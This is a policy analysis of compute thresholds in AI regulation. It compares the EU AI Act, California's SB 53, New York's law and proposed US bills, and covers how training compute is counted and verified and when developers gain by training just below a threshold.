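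Because a model had to meet both tests, a developer could have avoided the law by staying under either one. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10^26 FLOP of computing cost about $70 million. At that price, a model would have reached $100 million at about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, so the dollar test would have set the effective threshold. If computing prices then halved, that threshold would have risen to about 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP without any amendment to the law. The dollar test would also have raised some of the same problems as estimating a rule's cost, since a developer can reasonably value a chip-hour in different ways.

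Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by early December 2026, none of them law. The AI policy publication Transformer compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how much they would require before a release:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
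- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require the government's approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and could limit how fast capabilities grow.

Only the MONITOR Act would make approval a routine condition of release. A developer that keeps a model below the line in SB 53 avoids some publishing and reporting. Under an approval rule, it could also avoid months of waiting and the risk of a refusal, so it would have much more reason to keep its models below the line. Evaluators inside the company, as in the SAFE AI draft, would make that harder because they could see the runs that the developer considers exempt.

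None of the three would override stronger state laws, so developers would still have to classify their models under each state's rules as well.

### How the laws compare with OIRA's arrangement

Under Clinton's order, agencies classify their own rules, OIRA can overrule them, and catch-all tests supplement the $100 million line. The AI Act is the only one of these AI laws with all three features. Providers classify their own models, the Commission can disagree, and the criteria for designation serve as a catch-all, like the order's test for "novel legal or policy issues."

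The Commission is stronger than OIRA in some ways. OIRA has ten working days to object to an agency's label, while the Commission can designate a model at any time, including after real users have produced evidence of its abilities. The Commission can also fine a provider for misleading it, whereas an agency that submits a deliberately low estimate mainly risks its reputation with OIRA.

But OIRA gets a list of planned rules that includes the ones agencies consider insignificant, and it has used those lists to find significant rules that agencies hadn't marked as significant. The Commission has no equivalent list, because it gets notifications only about models that providers believe meet the condition. To find an unreported model, it depends on public benchmarks, the scientific panel, complaints and whistleblowers. These may be enough to find a popular chatbot, but they are unlikely to reveal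 a model that a company uses only internally or sells to a few customers.

The EU could fix much of this by requiring providers to send a one-page notice for any training run above, say, 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission would then know which models to look at, and the notice would bring no further duties.

California relies almost entirely on developers to classify their own models. The attorney general can sue a large developer that wrongly treats its model as exempt, but cannot extend the law to a model below 10^26 operations. New York adds an office that can question developers and write rules, but it has no catch-all test for bringing in models below the threshold. Authorities in both states can therefore act against a developer that misclassifies its model, but not against one that avoids the law by staying below the threshold.

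### Discretion against certainty

A fixed line lets developers know their duties before they train a model. Under SB 53, a company about to spend $70 million on computing can work out its duties from its own training plan. Under the AI Act, a provider might release a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and learn months later that it needs a full risk assessment, some of which would have been cheaper to do during training. A fixed line also gives officials less room to favor one company or punish another.

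Most developers would lose little of this certainty under the EU's approach. The Commission has to show that a model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, so a university that trains a model with 10^22 FLOP needn't worry. The uncertainty falls mostly on developers whose models are nearly as capable as the covered ones, and those are the models a regulator most needs to be able to cover. Developers very close to a fixed line don't have much certainty anyway, since whether they are covered may depend on how they count compute. The user criterion is less well targeted, since a modest European model could pass 10,000 business customers by being cheap and handling Polish invoices well.

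Discretion also makes it less profitable to train just below a line. Suppose the duties above the line would cost a developer €20 million, and a smaller run would cost it €5 million in lost performance. Under a fixed line, the developer saves €15 million by staying below. If the regulator can designate the smaller model anyway, the developer still loses the €5 million and might also have to pay the €20 million. Staying below is then profitable only if the chance of designation is below 75%.

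With 36 people evaluating models and no list of the runs just under the line, the chance today is probably far below that. The power to designate will discourage avoidance only if developers expect the Commission to use it. If the Commission designated a few capable models below 10^25 FLOP early on and published its reasons, developers would be more likely to expect further designations, and they would see how it applies the criteria.

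A fixed threshold is easier to defend in California, where the committee that analyzed SB 53 called the bill "very light-touch". A developer is unlikely to train a worse model just to avoid a transparency report, so the state loses little by lacking the power to designate models as covered. Lawmakers would have more reason to add that power if they later attached heavier duties, such as approval before release, to the same threshold.

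## Writing the counting rules for training compute

Suppose a developer trains a base model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and then uses another 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A law with a 10^26 threshold would cover this model only if it counted the stages together, because the total is 1.1 × 10^26 but neither stage reaches the threshold alone.

California and the EU both add up the compute from successive stages of training. SB 53's total includes later training and other material modifications, and the AI Act refers to the "cumulative" amount of computation. Drafters also have to decide how much compute to count when a developer starts from an older model's parameters, trains on answers written by a larger model, or makes several attempts and keeps the best.

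*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) recommends counting nearly all the compute a developer uses on a project, because developers will shift work into any activity the law exempts. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also tell providers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, but then exclude several large items. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

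| Work | Commission guidelines | Casper and colleagues | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later training by the same developer | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Training an older model whose parameters the developer reuses | Counted | Counted, unless it is someone else's free, open model | Counted, at least for the developer's own model |
| Training a teacher model | Not counted | Counted, with the same exception | Not mentioned |
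| Generating private training data | Counted | Counted | Not mentioned |
| Discarded runs and experiments | Mostly not counted | Counted if part of the project | Not mentioned |
| Work done only to reduce risk | Tests not counted, training counted | Not counted | Training counted, tests not mentioned |

The Commission has promised to revise the guidelines as the technology changes, and its numbers can change substantially. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the consultation draft suggested 10^22 FLOP as the threshold for a general-purpose model. The final text uses 10^23. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two different 2026 dates for the guidelines but describes the same 10^23 test, so this looks more like a dating mistake than a new version. The Commission's own page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025),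 gives the date as July 18, 2025.

### Later training by the same developer

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, point out that Biden's Executive Order 14110 didn't specify whether fine-tuning compute counted toward its threshold. California's vetoed SB 1047 would apparently have counted fine-tuning only if the base model was already above the threshold, so the model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP of pretraining would have stayed exempt.

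Pistillo and Villalobos recommend counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. Fine-tuning usually takes less than 1% of that compute, and at the end of 2024 the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone, too many for a regulator to follow. They based the 15% on a study of scaling laws. In its data, 14.4% more compute lowered a model's loss by about 2%, roughly the smallest improvement they could tell apart from noise. The 3 × 10^25 FLOP in the example is 37.5% of the base model's compute, so they would count it.

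That exemption is harder to justify now, because it would probably have covered the reasoning training behind o1's higher science scores. Epoch AI reports a similar gain for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, whose score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% with reinforcement learning that used about a fifth as much compute as its base model's pretraining. Pretraining loss is a poor predictor of such gains. A 15% allowance also gives developers a second limit to stay under. A developer could pretrain a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, add 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning, and remain exempt with a total of 1.03 × 10^26 FLOP.

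The share of training compute used after pretraining is also growing. When the EU drafted the AI Act, pretraining made up 90–99% of the total, according to Epoch AI. By 2025, reasoning training was growing so quickly that Epoch AI thought it could soon make up most of the total. Growth that fast can't last, because reasoning training would soon need all of a developer's chips. Developers rarely publish the split, but the share used after pretraining has probably risen since then. A law that counted only pretraining would miss a large part of training compute.

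The simplest rule is to count the compute from everything the developer does to the model. The Commission considers it the same model from the start of its main pretraining run, whatever the provider later does to it, so releasing an update as "version 2" doesn't reset the count. A provider that expects to stay below the line must keep monitoring its total, even after release.

This means a model can cross the line while customers are already using it. If a developer releases a model at 9.7 × 10^25 FLOP and adds 10^24 every month, the fourth update takes it over 10^26. The law should specify what happens then, for example by giving the developer 60 days to comply before it publishes another update. In the EU, a provider might argue that updates after release don't count, because recital 111 of the Act mentions only methods used "prior to deployment".

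### Training that starts from an existing model

In model expansion, a developer copies a trained model's parameters into part of a larger model and then trains the larger one. If the law counts only the second run, a developer could train a small model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, train the expanded model with another 8 × 10^25, and report only the 8 × 10^25. The Commission's rule prevents this by also counting the compute used to train any parameters the developer started from.

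Pistillo and Villalobos go further and suggest lowering the US line to 5 × 10^25 or even 2 × 10^25 FLOP for expanded models. They cite studies in which expansion saved 20% to 76% of the compute needed to reach a given performance. A separate threshold seems unwise because many of these studies used small models such as BERT and GPT-2, and expansion is only one of many ways to train more efficiently. If the law gave each method its own threshold, developers and regulators would argue about which method a model had used. It makes more sense to lower the threshold for all models when training becomes more efficient.

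Counting rules are harder to write for free, open models. Casper and colleagues would leave these models out of the count because their developers often keep poor records and anyone can already download them. They would still count models that the same developer had released recently, perhaps in the previous six months. Otherwise a developer could publish a half-finished model, download it again and start counting from zero.

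Exempting the compute used to train open models leaves a lot out. If a company takes an open model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and adds 5 × 10^25, it would report only 5 × 10^25, although the finished model took 1.4 × 10^26 to train. Unlike the open model, the finished one wasn't available to everyone. Counting the open model's compute, estimated where records are missing, would better serve the threshold's purpose.

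### Distillation and synthetic data

The rules disagree most about distillation. Suppose a developer trains a teacher with 500 billion parameters using 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The teacher writes 10 trillion tokens of text, and the developer trains a student with 100 billion parameters on them. Running a model takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token and training takes about 6, so writing the text costs 10^25 FLOP and training the student costs 6 × 10^24. The student's total could then be:

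- 6 × 10^24 FLOP if the law counts only the student's training, which is below both the EU and US lines;
- 1.6 × 10^25 under the Commission's guidelines, which leave out the teacher's training but count the text it wrote, provided the text isn't public;
- about 2.2 × 10^26 under the approach of Casper and colleagues, which counts all three.

Casper and colleagues use DeepSeek-V3 to show how much a narrow count can leave out. DeepSeek reported direct development costs of less than $6 million, but that figure excluded the cost of R1, a stronger model that it used as a teacher.

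The teacher in the example is above both lines, but that doesn't always help. The AI Act applies only to models on the EU market, and the lawyer Harned pointed out in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* (2024) that a company might never sell the teacher there. The Commission's guidelines narrow this gap a little by treating a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for work essential to a product or service for others. It isn't clear whether teaching another model qualifies. In California, training the teacher makes the company a frontier developer but doesn't bring the student under the law.

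Pistillo and Villalobos offer two remedies. One is to cover every student model whose teacher is above the line. The other is to make the line ten times lower for students, because some distilled models are about a tenth the size of their teachers. But tenfold is near the top of the range. In one experiment they cite, the best distilled models needed 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction.

Either remedy would catch some harmless models, such as a tiny one distilled from a frontier model to translate menus on a phone, and so would counting the teacher's training in full. A fairer rule would presume that the law covers a student whose teacher is above the line, and let the developer rebut this by showing that the student is much less capable. The EU already has a procedure for such arguments, but California would have to create one.

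A developer that buys answers from another company's model can't be expected to know how that company trained it. Casper and colleagues would accept a reasonable estimate based on what the developer paid.

Synthetic data, meaning training data generated by a model, raises a similar problem even without a larger teacher. Epoch AI estimates that generating such data took about 25% of the pretraining budget for Microsoft's phi-4, which it calls a relatively extreme case. The Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, including data the developer discards. If a model writes 100 answers and the developer trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts.

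The rejected answers can make up most of the total. Suppose a model writes 100 answers of equal length and is then trained on 10 of them. Per parameter and per token of answer length, the writing takes 200 operations and the training takes 60, for a total of 260. Leaving out the rejected answers would reduce the count to 80. The same reasoning should apply to the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning. This rule requires more record-keeping, since the developer has to log everything its models generate for training.

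The guidelines don't count publicly accessible synthetic data, because developers may not be able to distinguish it from other text on the internet. This makes sense for data that others generated, but a developer knows which data it generated itself. The six-month rule that Casper and colleagues propose for a developer's own open releases would also work for this data.

The Commission also excludes the training of reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning, but the reason is less clear. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI researchers partly credited reward models for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Developers know how much compute they use to train reward models, so counting it would take little extra work.

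### Discarded runs, repeated calculations and safety work

Suppose a developer trains three versions of a model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP each and releases the best one. Casper and colleagues would count all three runs, for a total of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, while the Commission would probably count only the released version's 4 × 10^25, because it leaves out experiments that improve a model only through what people learn from them.

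On this point the Commission has the better rule. The best of three versions is likely to be slightly better than the average one, but nowhere near as capable as a model trained with three times the compute. Counting failed attempts would also discourage experiments, including ones that make training safer, and would require someone to decide where a project begins. Casper and colleagues admit that this will sometimes be ambiguous, because a company's research projects overlap.

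A discarded run should count if its parameters or data end up in the finished model. If a developer stops a run after 3 × 10^25 FLOP, saves the parameters and resumes from them a month later, the 3 × 10^25 FLOP should count toward the total.

Repeated calculations can matter just as much near the threshold. To save memory, chips often discard intermediate results and calculate them again later. Doing this throughout a run adds about 2 operations to the usual 6 per parameter and token, so a run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP by the standard formula could be about 1.07 × 10^26 if every operation the hardware performs is counted. The repeats don't make the model any better, and the Commission leaves them out, but Casper and colleagues think such exclusions create loopholes. Either rule would work as long as the law states which one applies, since otherwise a developer can pick whichever count is lower.

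Casper and colleagues would exempt from the count any work that only reduces risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests. Without an exemption, a developer at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP would have a reason to skip a further 2 × 10^24 FLOP of safety training, because it would take the total past 10^26. But much safety training also makes a model more useful, and developers would be tempted to label as much training "safety" as they could. Casper and colleagues would therefore make developers justify each exemption in a report that an auditor could check. Capping exemptions at perhaps 2% of the total would limit how much compute went uncounted if the auditors were too generous.

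### Several models in one product

A product can also combine several models, each below the line. Harned describes an experiment in which researchers had six open models work from one another's answers. Together they beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on a test of how well models respond to instructions. Training each model took less than 10^26 FLOP, and it is unclear how current laws would count the combination.

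Under the Commission's rule for merging, a provider that blends the parameters of several models into one must include the compute used to train all of them. But the rule leaves unclear how to count training that the models share. Suppose a developer makes four copies of a 4 × 10^25 FLOP model, fine-tunes each with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and merges them. Adding four separate totals gives 1.68 × 10^26 FLOP, while counting the shared training once gives 4.8 × 10^25, the amount the developer actually used.

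When the models stay separate, a drafter could add up the compute of all those one developer trained to work together. Reagan's order dealt with rule splitting similarly, by letting the White House treat related rules as one. But most chatbots already contain small extra models that filter requests or recognize speech, and three 6 × 10^25 FLOP models for law, medicine and programming aren't equivalent to one model trained with 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP. Testing the whole product would reveal much more about its risks than adding up the compute.

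### When another company modifies the model

If a law counted all earlier training and applied to anyone who modified a model, a student who spent $50 fine-tuning a large open model could qualify as a frontier developer. SB 53 is vague on this point because it counts changes to an earlier model without specifying whose model. New York's act avoids the problem by excluding companies that only build on someone else's model.

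Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this will happen only in exceptional circumstances. If the original model had systemic risk, the new provider also takes on the systemic-risk duties. The Commission chose a fraction because a fixed amount would be harder on companies that modify large models, which take more compute to train on the same data.

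The fraction gives odd results both for models near the EU line and for much larger ones. Suppose one company releases a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^24. The total of 1.1 × 10^25 is above the EU line, but neither company would normally have to notify the Commission, because the first is below the line and the second has added only 22%. A company could also add 9 × 10^25 FLOP to a model trained with 3 × 10^26 without becoming its provider. SB 1047's fixed limit of 3 × 10^25 would have covered that addition.

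If a company can't find out or estimate the original compute, its limit for modifying a model with systemic risk is instead a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For the 3 × 10^26 model, that limit would be 30 times lower only because the original developer hadn't disclosed its total compute. Requiring developers to tell their customers the total would fix this with almost no extra work.

A drafter could close the other two gaps by also making a modifier responsible when its work takes the combined total over the line, or when it adds more than a fixed amount. A minimum share of, say, 5% would protect small companies that happen to fine-tune a model just below the line. The law should also treat companies in a formal partnership as one developer, as Casper and colleagues recommend, so that two partners can't each train and report half of a model.

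A definition along these lines might read:

Training compute means all operations the developer or its partners use to train a model, before or after its release. It includes training reward models and any earlier model whose parameters the developer used, with shared work counted only once. It also includes generating training data, even if the data is rejected, unless the data came from a public source outside the company. It excludes testing, calculations repeated to save memory, and abandoned runs that contributed neither parameters nor data.

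The rules for student models and for modifications by other companies would need separate clauses, because they determine who has duties rather than how to count training compute.

### Computation spent when people use the model

Even a complete count of training compute leaves out the computation a model uses to answer requests after training. A model can often do better if it generates more reasoning before answering, or if it writes many answers and a program picks the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation per request can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP might then perform like one trained with 10^26. The gains usually level off after that, except in mathematics and programming, where using 100,000 to a million times the usual computation per request can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold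 increase in training compute.

These are rough figures from research published between 2022 and 2024, mostly before developers began training models to reason at length. In one of the experiments behind them, having a model write ten times as many answers to mathematics problems helped about as much as five times more training compute. Newer evidence suggests the effect is still large, though it is harder to isolate. Epoch AI reports that o1 scored 95% on a set of difficult mathematics problems, against 50% for GPT-4o, but o1 had both extra training and more time to think. Giving o3, a later OpenAI model, access to tools also raised its scores considerably without any more training.

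Pistillo and Villalobos suggest converting the extra computation into an equivalent amount of training and adding it to the total. This would be very hard to apply because the conversion rate differs between tasks and users often decide how much computation a model uses. The same model could be below the line for a customer who wants a recipe and above it for one who pays for a thousand attempts at a proof. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, doubts that the AI Act's wording on training compute would cover this kind of reasoning unless someone read it quite broadly. Pretraining seemed to be stalling when Caputo wrote, and OpenAI's loss figures have since contradicted that, but the legal point doesn't depend on it.

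Cost limits the problem. If an ordinary request costs one cent, using a thousand times more computation raises the price to $10, so few people will do it routinely. But someone trying to break into a bank's computers might pay $10 a request. The law should therefore leave the computation used to answer requests out of the count, and require developers of covered models to test them with tools and a lot of computation per request. This requirement would not cover models below the line, which a regulator can reach only with some other trigger.

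### Checking the reported total

A single reported total is difficult to check, because the regulator can't see which work the developer left out. Casper and colleagues want an itemized report that explains every estimate and exemption. For the model in the first example, it might list 8 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining, 2.2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, 5 × 10^24 for generating data and 3 × 10^24 for other fine-tuning. If the regulator disagrees with the developer about whether generating data counts, it can recalculate the total. The EU asks only for the total to two significant figures and a description of how the provider estimated it.

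The Commission also accepts any estimate that the provider believes is accurate to within 30%. A provider could therefore report 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith for a model that used 1.04 × 10^25. That margin is reasonable before training starts, but a developer has much better information afterwards. The law could accept a rough forecast at first and require a final figure from the developer's logs within a month after training ends.

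None of this helps if only developers above the threshold have to report. A short notice for runs just below the threshold, like the one suggested earlier for the EU, could include the itemized total. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the notice might apply to runs above 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

Casper and colleagues also recommend separate thresholds for compute and cost, with either one enough to trigger the law. (SB 1047 required a new model to exceed both.) A developer can keep its costs down by using machine-generated data, which is cheap but takes a lot of compute, or keep its compute down by paying people to write the data. To avoid the law under this proposal, it would have to keep both down at once. Invoices also give auditors a second way to check the compute figure, although a dollar figure is easier to understate.

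Spreading training across several sites could make totals harder to verify, but Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replies that a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model would risk a great deal by lying to the government about it. That is a good argument about outright lies, but it is less reassuring about vague rules, because a developer that leaves out 3 × 10^25 FLOP of work the law never mentions hasn't lied.

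## Which developers would gain by training below the line

A developer can stay below a compute threshold by training less, however carefully lawmakers write the counting rules. But it then has a weaker model, whereas an agency that lowers its cost estimate to stay under $100 million still gets the rule it wanted. The developer gains only if the duties above the threshold would cost more than it loses by having a weaker model.

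Put as a formula, a developer stops at the threshold if

V(C) − V(T) < K

where:

- C is the training compute the developer would choose if there were no law;
- T is the threshold, here 10^26 FLOP;
- V(C) and V(T) are what the developer expects to earn from a model of each size, after paying for the computing;
- K is the full cost of the duties that apply above the threshold, including staff time, audits, delay and extra liability.

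K includes only costs that depend on crossing the line. If a company would test its model for dangerous abilities anyway, the law may add little more than the cost of writing up the results.

### A small cut and a deep one

Suppose one developer plans a run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP and another plans 5 × 10^26. If both stop at the line of 10^26 FLOP, the first gives up 23% of its run and the second gives up 80%. Better methods will eventually let each build its planned model within that limit. If training becomes three times as efficient every year, the first developer has to wait about three months (ln 1.3 ÷ ln 3 = 0.24 years) and the second about 18 months.

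The threefold rate is an assumption. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* found a similar rate, with the compute needed for a given performance halving about every eight months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months). Newer estimates are mostly higher. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites one of about sixfold a year, and Anson Ho of Epoch AI gives tenfold as his best guess. At tenfold, the waits shrink to about six weeks and eight months.

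Putting a dollar value on the cut requires two more assumptions. The first is that a run at the line costs about $50 million. Pistillo and Villalobos put it at around $100 million, using 2024 figures, but the amount of computing that a dollar spent on AI chips buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The same run might therefore cost about $40 million now, or a little more because chips are only part of the bill. The second assumption is that every doubling of compute adds the same amount to a model's earnings.

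A developer that can buy as much compute as it likes will keep adding more until the last dollar brings in only one more dollar. The loss from stopping at the line is then

V(C) − V(T) = P × (r ln r − r + 1)

where P is the cost of a run at the line and r is C divided by T. In this formula, P × r ln r is the earnings the developer gives up and P × (r − 1) is the computing it saves.

| | Planned run of 1.3 × 10^26 | Planned run of 5 × 10^26 |
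|---|---|---|
| Share of the run given up | 23% | 80% |
| Wait at threefold a year | 3 months | 18 months |
| Wait at tenfold a year | 6 weeks | 8 months |
| Earnings given up | $17 million | $402 million |
| Computing saved | $15 million | $200 million |
| Net loss, V(C) − V(T) | $2 million | $202 million |

The first developer loses so little because the last part of its run was barely worth paying for. It would lose more if it had already rented the chips and had no other use for them, since stopping early would then save nothing. It would also lose more if a shortage of chips, rather than their price, had limited its run to 1.3 × 10^26.

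Waiting for better methods doesn't close the gap with competitors, because they can use the same methods. After 18 months the second developer could match the model it had planned, but a rival still training with 5 × 10^26 FLOP would have improved by as much. The rival would probably also be using more compute by then, since the largest training runs grow about fivefold a year.

That growth makes staying below the line expensive after the first model. A company that wants to train with 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP this year and grows at the same pace will want 6.5 × 10^26 next year. Its loss from stopping at the line would rise from $2 million to more than $200 million, even if chips keep getting cheaper. A growing company might therefore hold back one model, but it would rarely gain by holding back the next.

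Its models might also improve more slowly than the threefold rate suggests if, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found, some of the gain comes only with larger runs.

### What compliance costs

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with a draft of the AI Act for models of different sizes. At 10^26 FLOP, the total was about €1.4 million per model:

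- €644,000 for internal testing, by five extra people working for a little over five months on San Francisco salaries;
- €410,000 for outside evaluation;
- €360,000 for documentation and quality management.

The Future Society, a nonprofit that was arguing for stricter rules, put this cost at 0.07% of the developer's investment. But that investment is about €2 billion, most of it for chips that the developer can reuse for later models. The cost is about 3% of a $50 million computing bill for a single run. The estimate also covers the European Parliament's draft rather than the final Act, and it leaves out the costs of delay and liability.

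A duty only to report costs much less. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports from companies that trained models with more than 10^26 operations or had very large computing clusters. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies would have to report, and that this would take them 5,000 hours a year in total (Federal Register, 2024). *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) calculates that this is 333 hours each for 15 companies. At about $100 an hour, the rate for lawyers in a California cost assessment, that is $33,000 a year for each company.

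Industry groups thought the official figure was too low, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for annual reports instead of quarterly ones. The highest figure Rinehart found was $570,000 to $815,500 a year, a guess by the head of a cryptocurrency payments company. Rinehart also asked three chatbots, whose estimates ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours for the first year. None of this is good evidence, but even the highest guess is less than 2% of the cost of a training run at the line.

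The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models doesn't estimate the cost of compliance, according to *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act*. The article cites a German government estimate that complying with a different part of the Act, the rules for high-risk systems, costs roughly $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year after that.

California's and New York's duties probably cost between the Commerce Department's figure and The Future Society's. Large developers are probably nearer the second because of their safety frameworks and risk assessments. If the annual audit that Illinois will require cost five times as much as the outside evaluation in The Future Society's estimate, it would add a little over $2 million a year.

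Liability is harder to estimate, and much of it doesn't belong in K, because someone harmed by a model can sue its developer whether or not the model is above a threshold. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests that a court might treat heavy training compute as a sign that the harm was foreseeable. But that risk would rise gradually with compute and not jump at 10^26. A law that made developers strictly liable only above the line would add to K, by $10 million if a developer saw a 1% chance of a $1 billion judgment.

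With these figures, the formula gives the largest planned run for which stopping at 10^26 FLOP would pay.

| Cost of the duties (K) | Largest run worth cutting to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|
| $33,000 (Commerce Department's reporting proposal) | 1.04 × 10^26 |
| $1.5 million (The Future Society's estimate) | 1.25 × 10^26 |
| $15 million (ten times that) | 1.9 × 10^26 |
| $100 million | 3.6 × 10^26 |

Under duties like those The Future Society priced, a developer planning 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP would therefore probably do slightly better to cross the line than to stay below it. If K were $3 million instead of $1.5 million, staying below would be the better choice.

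The same paperwork matters more at the EU's lower line of 10^25 FLOP, because training runs there are cheaper. The Future Society estimated that compliance at that line would cost about €1 million. At the prices assumed here, the computing would cost $5 million, so developers planning runs of up to about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP could gain by stopping just below the line, unless they expected the Commission to designate the smaller model anyway.

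### Why licensing would change the answer

A reporting duty lets a developer release its model without waiting for approval, while under a licensing rule it has to wait and may be refused. Suppose approval takes three months, in which a model worth $400 million would have earned $60 million, and the regulator refuses one application in ten. The delay then costs the developer $60 million and the risk of refusal another $40 million. That makes K about $100 million before the developer has paid for tests or paperwork, and even a developer planning 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP would gain by stopping at the line.

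Delay puts a developer behind because models are soon outdated. *From AGI to ASI* conservatively estimates that effective compute, which combines more computing power with better methods, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, waiting three months sets a developer back about as much as cutting its training compute by 44%. A developer planning to use 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP would therefore do about as well by training at the line and releasing immediately as by training the larger model and waiting three months.

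A regulator can lower these costs without giving up its power to refuse a permit. It could commit to a deadline, as OIRA does with its 90-day limit, or let developers apply while training is still under way. It could also tell a refused applicant what to fix, so that the developer loses a few months rather than the whole model. Requiring the permit before training begins would spare a refused developer a wasted run, though developers' chips might stand idle while they wait.

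Some proposals would ban training above a high threshold, with few exceptions. K would then equal the entire value of crossing the line. Every law-abiding developer without an exemption would stay below it, as the drafters intended.

### Who would gain from stopping

The leading laboratories have the least to gain. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI capability, reports estimates that a frontier training program costs hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026, and projections that each model will cost $1 billion to $3 billion in late 2027. Under the same assumptions as before, a laboratory planning a run of 10^27 FLOP would lose about $700 million by stopping at 10^26. The real loss would probably be larger, because many customers want the best model available and would switch to a competitor.

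A laboratory also spends much more on research than on its final training runs. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. A smaller final run would save little of that budget and waste some of the research behind it. Compliance also costs these companies less than others, since they already have safety staff and run many of the tests.

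Companies planning runs of between one and two times the threshold have the most to gain. Many of them would be training their first model of that size, so they would have to hire people and set up procedures that a large laboratory already has. There may soon be many more such companies. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast between 45 and 148 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028. But the growth of each company's planned runs limits how long it would hold back. If K were $1.5 million, training just below the threshold would be worthwhile only for runs planned at between 10^26 and 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP. A company whose planned runs grow fivefold a year passes through that range in less than two months, so few companies will plan a model in that time. If K were $100 million, passing through the range would take more than nine months, long enough for most growing companies to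 plan a model within it.

Makers of specialized models mostly train far below 10^26 FLOP, so they don't have to decide whether to stop short of it. A lower threshold for a dangerous subject, like the 10^23 FLOP for biology models in Biden's order, could affect them much more. At the prices assumed here, computing for a run that size costs about $50,000, and 333 hours of reporting would cost two thirds as much. Stopping below the threshold could then be worthwhile for developers planning runs of up to about 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. However, the staff and laboratory data behind a biology model may be worth far more than the computing, and a weaker model would then be a bigger loss. Drafters who want a low threshold for biology should keep the reporting form short so that developers have less to gain by stopping below it.

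It is harder to tell whether developers that publish their models' parameters would gain by training below the line. They often earn less directly from each model, so they would lose less revenue by releasing a weaker one. Some duties are also harder for them to meet, because they can't monitor how people use a downloaded model or withdraw it after an incident. In the EU, they have a further reason to stay below the line, because the AI Act exempts free and open-source models from some documentation duties unless the models have systemic risk. Other people can also train a published model further, so its users may regain some of the capability the developer left out.

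An open developer may care most about prestige or about attracting customers to its other products. If it needs to publish the world's best open model to get either, it will behave much like a leading laboratory.

### Duties on the developer and duties in steps

Some duties apply to each model and others to the company as a whole. Suppose K is $3 million for a developer's first model above the line, with $2.5 million going to a safety framework, an audit and the staff to run them, and $500,000 to a report on the model. If the developer then keeps its second model below the line, it saves only the $500,000, because it already has to pay the other costs for its first model.

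California's law works partly this way. A large developer with one frontier model needs a safety framework whatever the size of its next model, so training the next one below the line mainly spares it a transparency report and some risk assessments. The Commerce Department's proposal would also have required a company that had reported a large run, and had nothing more to report, to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters. Each confirmation would have taken only a short email, but the company would have stayed in contact with the regulator for nearly two years after it dropped below the line.

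A company that has never crossed the line can still avoid the full $3 million by keeping all its models small. A law that attaches duties to the developer should also treat a company and its subsidiaries as one, or the company could set up a new subsidiary for each model.

Lawmakers can reduce the jump in costs at any one threshold by spreading the duties over several. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes a 2024 proposal, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, that would have required registration and benchmark tests for smaller models and a safety plan and permit for larger ones. Suppose a set of duties costs $15 million. If all of them start at 10^26 FLOP, a developer planning a run of 1.9 × 10^26 would gain by cutting it almost in half to stop at the threshold. If instead a third of them start at 10^26, another third at 2 × 10^26 and the rest at 4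 × 10^26, no developer would gain by cutting its run by more than about a third, or about a fifth at the top threshold.

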